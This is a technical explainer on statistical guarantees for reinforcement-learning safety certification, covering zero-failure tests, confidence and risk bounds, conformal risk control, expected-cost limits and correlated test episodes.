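A bad policy passes the test only if it avoids failure in every episode, so each extra episode multiplies its chance of passing by the same factor. At ε = 0.01, requiring another 69 clean episodes halves that chance. Reducing δ tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005, raises the test from 299 episodes to 528. Reducing ε tenfold instead, from 0.01 to 0.001, raises it to 2,995.

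In the certification example with a threshold of 10⁻⁹, the split between ε and δ that requires the fewest runs would need about 25 billion instead of three billion. This roughly eightfold increase would lower the combined bound from 0.05 to 10⁻⁹.

Zieglmeier and colleagues call the confidence level "inexpensive to tighten". The number of scenarios they need is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d),

where d is the number of adjustable quantities. For their controller of a simulated Boeing 747, d is 961, so ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ require 19,497 scenarios. Setting δ to 0.05 would save only 217 of them.

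The simulations used far fewer scenarios than the formula requires. With 50 scenarios, the aircraft controller broke no limits in 200 steps near the edge of the permitted range, while a standard controller broke them 82 times. This is good evidence for the controller in that simulation, but the certificate doesn't cover a controller built from so few scenarios. The certificate also applies to errors drawn from a recorded set, which may differ from the errors in later use.

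The same logarithm keeps the number of episodes per certificate manageable when a team issues many certificates together. GS and colleagues test policies over a grid of sensor and actuator noise levels. A team that wants 95% confidence that 100 such certificates are all true can give each a δ of 0.0005, by the union bound. At ε = 0.01, each certificate then requires 757 clean episodes instead of 299.

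A strict ε can be much harder to meet. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tests a rule under which a model answers when it is confident enough and otherwise defers. With an error limit of 20%, three combinations of model and question set received a certificate. With a limit of 10%, none did, although one of the three had an error rate of 8.1% on the test questions.

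### When a small δ is expensive

The logarithm depends on multiplying the probabilities of independent episodes. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of an average, doesn't need full independence, but it gives a much weaker result. If V = ε, the average number of failures per episode has variance ε(1 − ε)/n. A clean test means that this average fell short of its mean by ε, and Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of that to

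(1 − ε) / (nε).

The team then needs about 1/(εδ) episodes, so halving δ doubles the number of episodes. The even split, ε = δ = r/2, now needs the fewest, because for a fixed sum the product εδ is largest when the two are equal. It takes about 4/r² episodes, or four million for r = 0.001.

A small δ also takes many trials to check by experiment. Thomas and colleagues ran 200 simulated diabetes trials without an error, which supports a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1.5% on the algorithm's error rate in that simulation. Checking δ = 0.0001 in the same way would take almost 30,000 trials without an error. In practice, teams have to rely on the mathematics and its assumptions for a δ this small.

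### Bounding the average directly

A team that cares only about the average risk of one episode doesn't have to choose ε and δ. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) adjust a single setting λ until the average loss is at most α. For a robot, λ might be the distance it keeps from people, so a larger λ is more cautious.

Suppose the team has n recorded episodes and can calculate the loss Lᵢ(λ) that each would have had at every setting. Let B be the largest possible loss. The method picks the least cautious λ that satisfies

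(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B stands for the coming episode, as if it were certain to go as badly as possible.

To see why this works, suppose the team already knew the coming episode's loss. It could then choose the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 episodes was at most α. If every ordering of the episodes is equally likely, the coming one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is also at most α. The real method assumes the worst possible loss for the coming episode, so it never picks a less cautious setting than this one. As long as more caution never increases the loss, the expected loss is still at most α.

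With an indicator cost, B is 1. Even if no recorded episode fails, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so a target of 0.001 takes 999 episodes. With 1,999 episodes, the team can accept a setting at which one of them fails. Setting a limit at the largest observed value is the same method with no failures allowed. For a fixed policy that the test can only accept or reject, requiring 368 episodes without a failure keeps the probability that the policy passes and then fails below 0.001, if rejecting the policy counts as safe. The two-level split that took the fewest episodes needed about 10,200.

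Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on image models with a target loss of α = 0.1. One experiment limited the share of polyp pixels that a model missed in images of the gut. With 1,000 calibration images, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. Another experiment limited the share of objects missed in everyday photographs. With 4,000 calibration images, the average loss was 0.0996, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. The averages are just below the target, so the method was only slightly conservative, but the standard deviations show that individual splits often exceeded the target.

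The method fails badly if more caution can increase the loss, as when a car that brakes more often gets hit from behind more often. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B. The team can fix this by replacing each loss with the highest loss at any setting at least as cautious, but this gives useful results only when any increases in loss from added caution are small.

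### Conformal policy control

In reinforcement learning, changing the policy changes which actions the system takes, and its risk may rise and fall as a result. Prinster and colleagues designed their method for this case. It starts from a policy that already meets the risk limit and a new policy trained for better performance, then calculates how far the system may move from the old policy towards the new one.

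The method caps the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy takes a risky action 1% of the time and the new one takes it 30% of the time, a ratio of 30. A cap of 2 cuts the 30% to 2%. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the system takes the risky action 2.8% of the time. The system follows the safe policy if the cap is very low and the new policy if it is very high.

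The method estimates what each cap would do from data collected under earlier policies, starting with the safe one. If a capped policy takes an action twice as often as the policy that produced the data, episodes with that action count double. The method raises the cap step by step and stops before the weighted average loss, including an allowance for a worst-case next episode, exceeds α. It stops there even if a higher cap would pass the same check.

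A larger policy change needs more data. In the example with a cap of 2, the largest weight is about 2.8. For α = 0.001, the allowance for the next episode alone requires about 2,800 violation-free episodes from the safe policy, compared with 999 if the policy did not change.

The method needs a safe policy whose true risk is at most α, known action probabilities for every policy involved, and a stable distribution of situations. Even then the guarantee has an extra term:

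expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · s,

where s measures how much, in relative terms, the chosen cap would change on average if one data point were replaced. For rare catastrophes this term matters a great deal. With B = 1, α = 0.001 and s = 0.01, the limit is about 0.011, eleven times the target. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

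The method was tested on three data sets where a program chose its own training examples and had to avoid forbidden ones. It kept violations at the 20% target while the program's predictions improved, and in some cases the program predicted better than one without the constraint. In another experiment, a language model proposed sequences in a simplified version of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. Limits above 60% slightly improved the final results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. These targets are hundreds of times higher than 0.001, so the experiments are weak evidence of how the method would perform on rare catastrophes.

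### From the average back to a confidence level

An operator can't tell from an average risk of r whether their own policy meets the target. By Markov's inequality, the probability that V reaches ε is at most r/ε, but this bound is 1 when ε = r. If r = 0.001, up to 0.1% of runs could return a policy that always fails.

Failure rates above the target are common in practice. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, calculate that standard conformal prediction with 500 calibration points and a target of 10% has a 48% chance of producing a failure rate above 10%. If the limit is set at the largest of 999 values, the failure rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.001.

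Converting a single-episode risk into a two-level guarantee and back gives a much looser bound. Starting from r = 0.001, Markov's inequality gives a two-level guarantee for any ε, with δ = r/ε. The combined bound is lowest at ε = δ = √r ≈ 0.032, where it is 0.062. A team that received only the two-level guarantee would have to quote a risk 62 times the original.

Knowing how the limit was set can give a much tighter bound than Markov's inequality. If the limit is the largest of 999 independent values, the Beta law gives a probability of just under 5% that V exceeds 0.003. Markov's inequality shows only that this probability is at most 33%.

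At a given threshold, a two-level guarantee requires a stricter rule than the standard method. With 500 calibration points and a target of 10%, the standard method can accept a setting with 49 errors. For 90% confidence that the failure rate itself is at most 10%, a correction that Hultberg and colleagues cite allows only 32 errors, while an exact binomial calculation allows about 40.

### Which guarantee suits which operator?

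A limit on the average suits a manufacturer that calibrates thousands of machines separately, because lucky calibrations on some machines offset unlucky ones on others. Prinster and colleagues consider it the natural guarantee for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular situation. It also allows better performance. In their medical question-answering experiment, a method that limits the average share of false claims kept at least as many true claims as one with a two-level guarantee, and often many more.

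An operator who certifies one policy and uses it for years depends on a single calibration, and so has good reason to accept the added demands of a two-level guarantee. So does an operator who keeps collecting data and updating the limit, because a guarantee on the average at each fixed sample size may not hold if the operator uses the results to decide when to deploy.

An ordinary two-level guarantee has this weakness too. Hultberg and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the failure rate of a method with a standard correction will exceed its target infinitely often as the data grow. Their correction keeps the failure rate below the target at every sample size at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The combined bound then holds whenever the operator decides to stop, provided the next episode is independent of the data collected so far. However, the safety margin is wider at each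 sample size, and the operator has to wait longer for the first useful limit.

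## What if the cost is not a yes-or-no failure?

Many safe reinforcement learning methods limit a cost that can take more than two values. A delivery robot might incur a cost of 1 for every second it spends too close to a pedestrian, so one episode could have a total cost of 0 and another a total of 400. The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the returned policy has an expected cost of at most τ per episode. Here τ is an amount of cost, so it can be larger than 1.

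The derivation of the combined bound assumes a cost of 0 or 1 when it treats the expected cost as a probability and when it caps the cost under a false certificate at 1. Neither step works for a cost that can exceed 1. With τ = 25 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 25 + 0.05 − 1.25 = 23.8. This can't be a probability, and it doesn't bound the average cost either, because a policy with a true certificate may cost 25 on average.

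### From an expected cost to a probability

Suppose the cost C is never negative and a catastrophe always costs at least c. If a policy's expected cost is at most τ, Markov's inequality gives

P(C ≥ c) ≤ τ / c.

A limit on the expected cost is therefore also a two-level guarantee for the event C ≥ c, with τ/c as its threshold. For τ < c, the combined bound becomes

P(catastrophe) ≤ τ/c + δ − δτ/c.

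No smaller bound follows from τ, c and δ alone. Suppose that, with probability 1 − δ, the method returns a policy that costs c in an episode with probability τ/c and 0 otherwise, so its expected cost is exactly τ. With probability δ, the method returns one that costs c in every episode. The guarantee holds, and the marginal probability of a catastrophe equals the bound.

How often a catastrophe can happen under a limit on mean cost depends on the cost the designer assigns to it. With a limit of τ = 25, collisions can happen in at most 2.5% of episodes if each has a cost of 1,000, and in at most 0.25% if each has a cost of 10,000. But the higher cost also makes the limit harder to certify. If no episode can have a higher cost than a collision, showing with 95% confidence that the mean is at most 25 takes 119 episodes without any cost when a collision is assigned 1,000, and 1,197 when it is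 assigned 10,000.

### The benchmark limit of 25

The best-known limit of this kind is an expected cost of 25 per episode, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei used for their experiments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. A step costs 1 if anything unsafe happens in it and 0 otherwise, and the cost of an episode is the sum over its 1,000 steps. Safety Gym leaves the limit to the designer, but others have kept 25. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, uses it as a target, and *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) uses it as the default for eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym.

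With τ = 25, the chance of 100 or more unsafe steps in an episode is at most 25/100 = 0.25, or 0.2875 after allowing for a 5% chance that the policy's average exceeds τ. A policy that averages exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode could reach the 0.25 limit by having 100 in one episode out of four and none in the others.

The threshold τ = 25 does not limit the chance of at least one unsafe step. For c = 1, the bound τ/c is 25, which is no constraint because a probability can never exceed 1. A policy that takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode meets the threshold, even though none of its episodes is safe.

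Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an expected cost treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. One robot might touch a hazard for one step at a time, 25 times in every episode, while another stays inside it for all 1,000 steps of one episode in 40. Both have an expected cost of 25. Eckel and colleagues propose averaging the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, which would give the first robot a score of 1 and the second 25. This measure is still an average, so limiting the risk of a single episode with it requires Markov's inequality.

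Published results often give the standard deviation of the cost as well as the mean, and the two together reveal more than the mean alone. If a non-negative cost has mean m and standard deviation s, the share of episodes with any cost at all is at least

m² / (m² + s²).

The share that cost 100 or more is at most

s² / (s² + (100 − m)²),

by Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. The table applies both formulas to some of the results that Liu and colleagues report from 500 test episodes per method, 100 for each of five trained policies. SAC-Lag is a standard method that penalises cost and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. SAC-SGPC is their own addition to it, which also steers training towards nearby actions with a lower predicted cost.

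| Task and method | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Episodes with some cost | Episodes costing 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, SAC-Lag | 21.3 | 24.4 | at least 43% | at most 9% |
| Navigation, SAC-SGPC | 12.6 | 16.7 | at least 36% | at most 4% |
| Hopping, SAC-Lag | 17.1 | 34.1 | at least 20% | at most 14% |
| Hopping, SAC-SGPC | 4.0 | 6.9 | at least 25% | at most 0.5% |

All four mean costs are below 25, yet in each case at least a fifth of the episodes had an unsafe step. Far fewer than the 25% of episodes that the limit allows had a cost of 100 or more. These percentages describe only the 500 episodes, so a certificate for future episodes would also need a margin for sampling error.

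### Counting unsafe steps

A much stricter limit on the same sum does protect the whole episode. Let N be the number of unsafe steps. Markov's inequality with c = 1 gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N],

and E[N] is the sum of the probabilities that each step is unsafe. To keep the chance of any violation at 1%, the expected number of unsafe steps has to be at most 0.01, a limit 2,500 times stricter than 25.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) builds on this conversion. It calls a policy safe only if, with high probability, the policy stays in the safe region for the whole episode. Earlier work required only that each step be safe with high probability. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, fewer than one in 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps will be safe throughout.

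Paternain and colleagues replace the whole-episode requirement with a limit on the sum of each step's probability of being unsafe. They do this because standard reinforcement learning algorithms can optimise sums over steps but have no straightforward way to optimise the probability that an entire episode is safe. For 1,000 steps and a 1% limit, the average probability of an unsafe step must be at most 0.00001.

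This limit can be far stricter than necessary, because violations tend to come in runs. The exact relation is

P(N ≥ 1) = E[N] / E[N | N ≥ 1].

If a failed episode has 50 unsafe steps on average, then keeping E[N], the expected number of unsafe steps per episode, to 0.01 requires a failure probability of at most 0.0002. To guarantee that some policy meets their limit, Paternain and colleagues require that a policy exists that fails in at most one episode in 100,000. This stricter rate allows for the extreme case in which a violation lasts all 1,000 steps.

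The conversion also requires every violation to have a minimum cost. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, assigns a fixed cost to some violations, such as breaking a speed limit. For others, the cost grows with severity, as when a robot rises above a permitted height. If any excess counts as a failure, a robot that slightly exceeds the height in every episode has a failure probability of 1 but an expected cost near zero. The designer then has to count the steps the robot spends above the permitted height instead of measuring how far above it the robot went.

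Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, reject positive limits for systems in which any cost is catastrophic. They argue that no catastrophic failure is acceptable and that a limit such as 25 explicitly permits some. With τ = 0, the problems above disappear, because a non-negative cost with mean 0 is 0 with probability 1, however the designer scales or discounts it. The combined bound is then δ. But no finite number of test episodes can show that a failure probability is exactly zero, so a certificate based on testing still needs a positive ε.

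### Discounted costs

With discounting, a late failure adds little to the expected cost, so a limit on that cost protects the later steps less. A failure at or before step t costs at least γ^t, and Markov's inequality gives

P(failure by step t) ≤ τ / γ^t.

For γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, this bound is 2.7% by step 100, 7.5% by step 200 and 56% by step 400. From step 459 onwards, it exceeds 100% and no longer limits the risk.

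Paternain and colleagues point out that discounting is equivalent to ending the episode at a random time. With γ = 0.99, the episode has a 1% chance of ending after each step. It reaches step 200 with probability 0.134, which is also the discounted weight of a failure at that step. The limit of 0.01 is therefore right for a robot that stops at random in this way, but much too weak for one that always runs for 1,000 steps.

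The designer can keep the probability of failure in the first T steps to at most ε by lowering the limit to εγ^T. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) builds this allowance into the cost of each step. The published formula adds the allowance where it should subtract it, which would make the constraint impossible to satisfy. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.0013 for 200 steps and about 0.0000004 for 1,000. Without discounting, a limit of 0.01 would be enough for either length.

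Some authors nevertheless call a discounted sum of failures a probability. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, train a driving policy under an expert that takes over in dangerous situations. They define the "expected cumulative probability of failure" as the expected discounted number of unsafe steps, and prove that it is at most

(e / (1 − γ)) · (1 + 1/η + further non-negative terms).

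Here e is the highest probability that the expert's own action is unsafe, and the expert takes over when its probability of choosing the learner's action is below η. With e = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the bound is at least 1.1. This is a valid limit on a discounted count, but it doesn't limit the chance of an accident, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

### The average cost when the certificate is false

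An operator who pays for damage may care about the average cost itself. Let C_max be the highest cost that an episode can have, and let q again be the probability of a false certificate. Then

E[C] ≤ q · C_max + (1 − q) · τ ≤ τ + δ(C_max − τ).

With τ = 25, C_max = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 25 + 0.05 × 975 = 73.75, almost three times the certified limit. About two-thirds of it comes from the 5% of runs with a false certificate. To keep the average at 30, δ would have to be about 0.005.

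Training can fail badly enough for the second term to matter. In one running task, Liu and colleagues report a mean cost of 195.3 for SAC-Lag, with a standard deviation of 389.3. These figures would fit four policies that almost never broke the speed limit and a fifth that broke it in about 976 of its 1,000 steps, and an average over those training runs would describe neither kind of policy. The rewards fit the same pattern, with about 10,000 for the fifth policy and 1,600 for each of the others.

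The figure of 73.75 is a poor starting point for bounding a probability, because Markov's inequality would give a limit of only 0.7375 on the chance of 100 or more unsafe steps. Applying the inequality first to the policies with true certificates, then accounting for the chance that a certificate is false, gave a tighter limit of 0.2875.

One way to lower C_max is to stop the episode when its cost reaches a set amount. *OmniSafe* includes algorithms that stop the episode at the cost limit, and reports a mean cost of exactly 25.00 for some of them. Since the cost was capped at 25, this implies that practically every episode reached the cap. If the system can stop safely, stopping early makes an episode with 100 unsafe steps impossible, but it doesn't prevent the first 25.

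If the cost has no upper limit, the guarantee puts no finite bound on the average cost. Suppose that, with probability δ, the method returns a policy whose expected cost is M, and otherwise returns one that never incurs any cost. The guarantee holds for every M, but the average cost is δM, which can be arbitrarily large. The bound on the probability of a catastrophe still holds, because each catastrophe counts once, however high its cost.

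If costs are unbounded, testing alone also cannot certify τ itself. A loss of 1,000,000 with probability 0.0001 adds 100 to the expected cost, but there is a 97% chance that it would not appear in 299 episodes.

### A high average reward can hide catastrophes

High-confidence policy improvement, in its usual form, guarantees a minimum average return, where the return is the total reward of an episode. Suppose the current policy earns 10 in every episode. A new policy earns 12 in 95% of episodes and has a catastrophe, with a return of −20, in the other 5%. Its average is

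0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × (−20) = 10.4.

The new policy is better by this measure, and with enough data, a method that requires an average of at least 10 will approve it at any confidence level the user chooses.

Markov's inequality doesn't apply directly to returns that can be negative. If no episode can earn more than R_max, however, it applies to the shortfall from R_max. For an average return of at least m and a catastrophe that returns at most R_cat,

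P(catastrophe) ≤ (R_max − m) / (R_max − R_cat).

With R_max = 12, m = 10 and R_cat = −20, the limit is 2/32, or 6.25%. If some episodes could earn 30, the limit would be 40%, because better episodes can make up for more catastrophes. With R_max back at 12, a catastrophe would have to count as −188 to bring the limit down to 1%.

Ray and colleagues argue against using such penalties to handle safety, because a designer can't check in advance which penalty corresponds to the safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the policy behaves unsafely, and if it is too severe, the policy may learn nothing useful. They recommend keeping reward and safety cost separate and setting a limit on the safety cost.

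### Repairs

The simplest fix is to certify an indicator cost. The designer defines the catastrophe, assigns a cost of 1 the first time it happens, and then moves the episode into an absorbing state, which it cannot leave and which adds no further cost. The original combined bound then applies, provided costs are not discounted.

A team can train a policy with a graded cost and then run the zero-failure test on the finished policy. The graded cost gives the learning algorithm more information because it rates a near miss as better than a crash. If "failure" means 100 or more unsafe steps in an episode, 299 episodes without a failure support an upper limit of 1% on its probability, whatever the average cost.

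A chance constraint adds a similar requirement to the training problem by limiting P(C ≥ c), the probability that an episode's cost C reaches a chosen level c. This probability is the expectation of an indicator cost that is 1 when C ≥ c and 0 otherwise, so the limit serves directly as ε.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 10%. Ray and colleagues mention both it and chance constraints as alternatives to a limit on the mean. Suppose the worst 10% of episodes cost at most 25 on average, and let p be the probability of a cost of 100 or more. If p were above 0.1, the worst 10% would all cost at least 100, so p is smaller than that. The catastrophes then make up a share p/0.1 of the worst episodes and contribute at least 100 · p/0.1 to their average. Therefore

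100 · p / 0.1 ≤ 25, or p ≤ 0.025.

This is a tenth of what the same limit on the overall mean allows. The bound is exact for a policy that has 100 unsafe steps in 2.5% of episodes and none in the others.

The next table compares the guarantees for 1,000-step episodes in which each unsafe step costs 1. All of them have δ = 0.05.

| What the certificate limits | Bound on 100 or more unsafe steps | Bound on at least one |
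|---|---|---|
| mean cost at most 25 | 0.2875 | none |
| mean of the worst 10% at most 25 | 0.0738 | none |
| P(C ≥ 100) at most 0.01 | 0.0595 | none |
| P(C ≥ 1) at most 0.01 | 0.0595 | 0.0595 |
| mean cost at most 0.01 | 0.0501 | 0.0595 |

A CVaR limit still permits frequent mild violations, because 25 unsafe steps in every episode gives a CVaR of exactly 25. CVaR is also harder to estimate than the mean, since only 100 episodes out of 1,000 are in the worst 10%. Sometimes the mean m and standard deviation s are enough to show that the limit was met, because the worst 10% can't average more than m + 3s. For SAC-SGPC on the hopping task, this bound is 4.0 + 3 × 6.9 = 24.7, so those 500 episodes also met the stricter limit. On the navigation task the bound is 62.7, which is too high to show whether the limit was met.

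When nobody knows how large a cost can become, a quantile is safer than any average. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) uses the largest of N independent costs as a limit, just as the fence was placed at the robot's longest stopping distance. This works for any distribution of costs. If the largest cost in 299 episodes is 80, the team has 95% confidence that at most 1% of episodes have a cost above 80, but it doesn't know how far above 80 those costs might be.

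Akella and colleagues checked the method on three known distributions with 5,000 samples per trial. All 360 of their limits were at or above the true quantile. At the strictest setting, ε = 0.001, the theory guarantees this in at least 99.3% of trials.

### What the guarantees cost

Safety limits can greatly reduce reward. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, one penalty-based method came close to meeting the cost limit of 25, but on average it earned only 24% as much reward as the same algorithm without a limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which is designed to satisfy the limit at every update, kept 78% of the unconstrained algorithm's reward, but its excess cost was still 59% of that algorithm's.

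A stricter limit reduces reward more on some tasks than on others. When Liu and colleagues lowered the limit from 25 to 5, the reward of SAC-SGPC fell by about 8% on a walking task and 27% on the navigation task. Neither their method nor the methods they compare it with have a confidence guarantee. On the hopping task with a limit of 5, one of those other methods had a mean cost of 390.

Wagner and colleagues explain why a limit of zero can reduce reward especially sharply. If a room contains both a reward and a dangerous switch, the best policy enters the room and leaves the switch alone. A policy that still sometimes presses the switch can reduce its cost by staying out of the room, which is what CPO does. If the initial policy enters the room half the time, CPO never earns more than half the available reward.

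Their own method requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to learn about the switch. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that an idealised version converges to zero cost and to the best reward that a zero-cost policy can earn. This result describes the limit of infinitely many exact updates, so it gives no δ for a policy after finite training.

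*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the budget for summed costs with a constraint on survival at each step. Meeting one doesn't always mean meeting the other. On a task where a car must press buttons, a version with a fixed penalty setting either exceeded the benchmark's cost limit of 25 or lost most of its reward.

Mestres and colleagues offer a two-level guarantee. They calculate how many episodes are enough for an update to turn one safe policy into another with a probability the user chooses. The method saves data by reusing episodes from earlier policies. With their special step cost, "safe" can mean that the whole episode stays in the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε, so the ordinary combined bound applies. But the chosen probability covers only one update, so the chances of failure add up over a training run,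 as they do over many certificates.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) guarantees with high probability that the expected cost stays below its limit in every episode of training. The cost doesn't have to be an indicator, so the τ/c version of the bound applies to the risk of a catastrophe. The algorithm draws many random models of how the robot might move and accepts only a policy that meets a stricter limit in all of them. If at least one model is close enough to reality, the policy meets the original limit in reality.

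The guarantee requires bounded costs, a known limit on how far the real robot can differ from a prior model, and at least one policy that is safe for every robot within that limit. It can also require a huge number of models. A sufficient number is

ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ))),

where d is the number of quantities that describe the robot's state, B limits its difference from the prior model, and φ grows as the required match becomes closer. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 1, the formula gives about 490,000 models for d = 4 and 79 billion for d = 8. The models are simulations, so the expense is in computing and not in risky trials. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer models produce safe policies in practice, but their proof doesn't cover the smaller number.

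## What changes when episodes are not independent?

The calculation behind the 299-episode test multiplies 299 probabilities, which is correct only if the episodes are independent. If test episodes tend to fail together, the true δ is higher than stated. Deployed episodes also depend on one another, because they all run the same policy. This dependence doesn't change the combined bound for each episode, but it changes the risk over many episodes. If the next episode depends on the test data or takes place under new conditions, its failure probability may no longer be V.

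### Test episodes that fail together

Suppose a team runs 300 test episodes in 30 sessions of 10. The weather stays the same within a session, and in the extreme case all 10 episodes pass or all 10 fail. A policy with a failure rate of 0.01 then passes the test with probability

0.99^30 ≈ 0.74, instead of 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049.

The team would report a δ of 5% when it is actually 74%, and the combined bound would be 0.742 instead of 0.0595. At 95% confidence, 30 clean sessions show only that V is at most 9.5%. For a fixed policy, the probability of passing the test and then failing in a new session is at most 0.012, about ten times the maximum for 300 independent episodes.

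Usually the episodes in a session are only partly alike. Let ρ be the correlation between two episodes in the same session, and k the number of episodes per session. The variance of the average over n episodes is then 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent episodes, so the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With n = 300 and k = 10, this is 30 for ρ = 1 and 158 for ρ = 0.1.

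The formula describes the variance of an average, but a zero-failure test depends on the chance of seeing no failures, which can differ between policies with the same V and ρ. Suppose V is 0.01 and ρ is about 0.1. If failures always come in pairs within a session, a policy completes 30 sessions without a failure with probability 0.95^30, or 0.21. If instead all the episodes in a random tenth of the sessions pass or fail together, and episodes in the other sessions are independent, the probability is 0.065. The effective sample size gives 0.99^158, or 0.20, which is close to the highest value possible for that correlation.

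A clean test can't provide an estimate of ρ, because the correlation only shows when something fails. The team has to take ρ from earlier policies or avoid needing it, for example by counting sessions instead of episodes. If 299 independent sessions all pass, the team has 95% confidence that at most 1% of sessions contain any failure. The same bound holds for V, however the episodes within a session depend on one another.

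*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the same principle to models that answer each question several times. It resamples whole groups of answers, because treating repeated answers as independent understates the standard error. Resampling doesn't help after a test with no failures, because every resample will also have no failures.

### Doubt about independence

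An assessor may think that the tests are probably independent without being sure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, add this doubt to conservative Bayesian inference. Their model has two unknowns: the probability x that a demand fails, and the probability λ that another failure follows a failure. The chance of n clean demands is

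(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ = x, the demands are independent and the chance of n clean demands reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. When x = 0.01 and λ = 0.9, runs of failures average ten demands, and the chance of 300 clean demands is 0.73, almost the same as for the sessions. When λ = 1, the first outcome repeats forever, so the chance of a clean test is 1 − x for every n. A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) just above 10⁻⁴ then passes a test of any length with probability 0.9999.

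The nuclear example uses a target probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴, the target for the hardware backup at Sizewell B. Three assessors start with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the system meets this target. Each also assigns a 5% probability to positive dependence between successive tests and 5% to negative dependence. At first, the conservative confidence stays close to the figure that assumes independence. As tests without failures accumulate, the figure that assumes independence approaches 100%, while the conservative one rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. The fall starts latest for the assessor who began with 83% confidence.

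A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose an assessor gives these probabilities before the test:

- 75% to a pfd of 10⁻⁵ with independent demands;
- 20% to a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ with independent demands;
- 5% to a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ with λ = 1.

| Clean demands | Confidence that the system meets 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 35,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 9% |

The early tests count mostly against the 20%. But even a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ has less than a 1% chance of handling half a million demands without a failure, while the fully dependent system still has a 0.9999 chance. Total dependence therefore explains a failure-free record of that length better.

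Doubt about negative dependence has almost no effect on confidence, because if failures and successes alternated, a failure would have appeared early. The fall in confidence comes entirely from positive dependence, and the method is designed to assume the worst form of it. In the simpler calculation, confidence would keep rising if the assessor could rule out runs averaging ten or more failures.

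The assessor can sometimes rule out dependence between episodes. Failures can cluster because inputs drift into a region the software handles badly, or because one failure corrupts the software's internal state. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, consider independence achievable for a reactor's protection system, which normally resets after each shutdown and so starts every test from the same state. A team testing a policy in simulation can also achieve it by restarting the simulator and drawing new random conditions each time. Restarting does not fix a faulty failure detector, which lets a bad policy pass every test, just as λ = 1 does.

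*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to assessors who can state only a few beliefs. In its nuclear example, an assessor is 70% confident that the system has no faults. A fault-free system passes every test, so a long run of passes is not evidence against it, and confidence levels off instead of falling sharply. If the assessor also sees a 5% chance that test results are positively dependent, the limit is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05), or about 93%, because more passes can't distinguish a fault-free system from one whose results are fully dependent.

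The paper's other main example concerns self-driving cars, where the target is at most one fatal event per 100 million miles. Salako and Zhao assume that such software can't be fault-free, so a long record without failures eventually lowers confidence here too. A record with an isolated failure can eventually support more confidence than a perfect one, because a failure followed by a success shows that λ is below 1, and later successes count as evidence again. Each additional failure still greatly increases the distance that the cars have to cover, and consecutive failures increase it further.

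### One policy, many episodes

After certification, an operator usually runs the policy more than once. Each episode fails with probability E[V], so the combined bound applies to each one. The expected number of failures in m episodes is at most m times the bound, because expectations add whether or not the episodes are independent.

The probability of at least one failure is different. Once the policy is fixed, suppose its episodes are independent. They are still dependent from the operator's point of view, because the operator doesn't know V and a failure in one episode suggests that V is high. The chance of at least one failure is

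E[1 − (1 − V)^m] ≤ δ + (1 − δ) · (1 − (1 − ε)^m).

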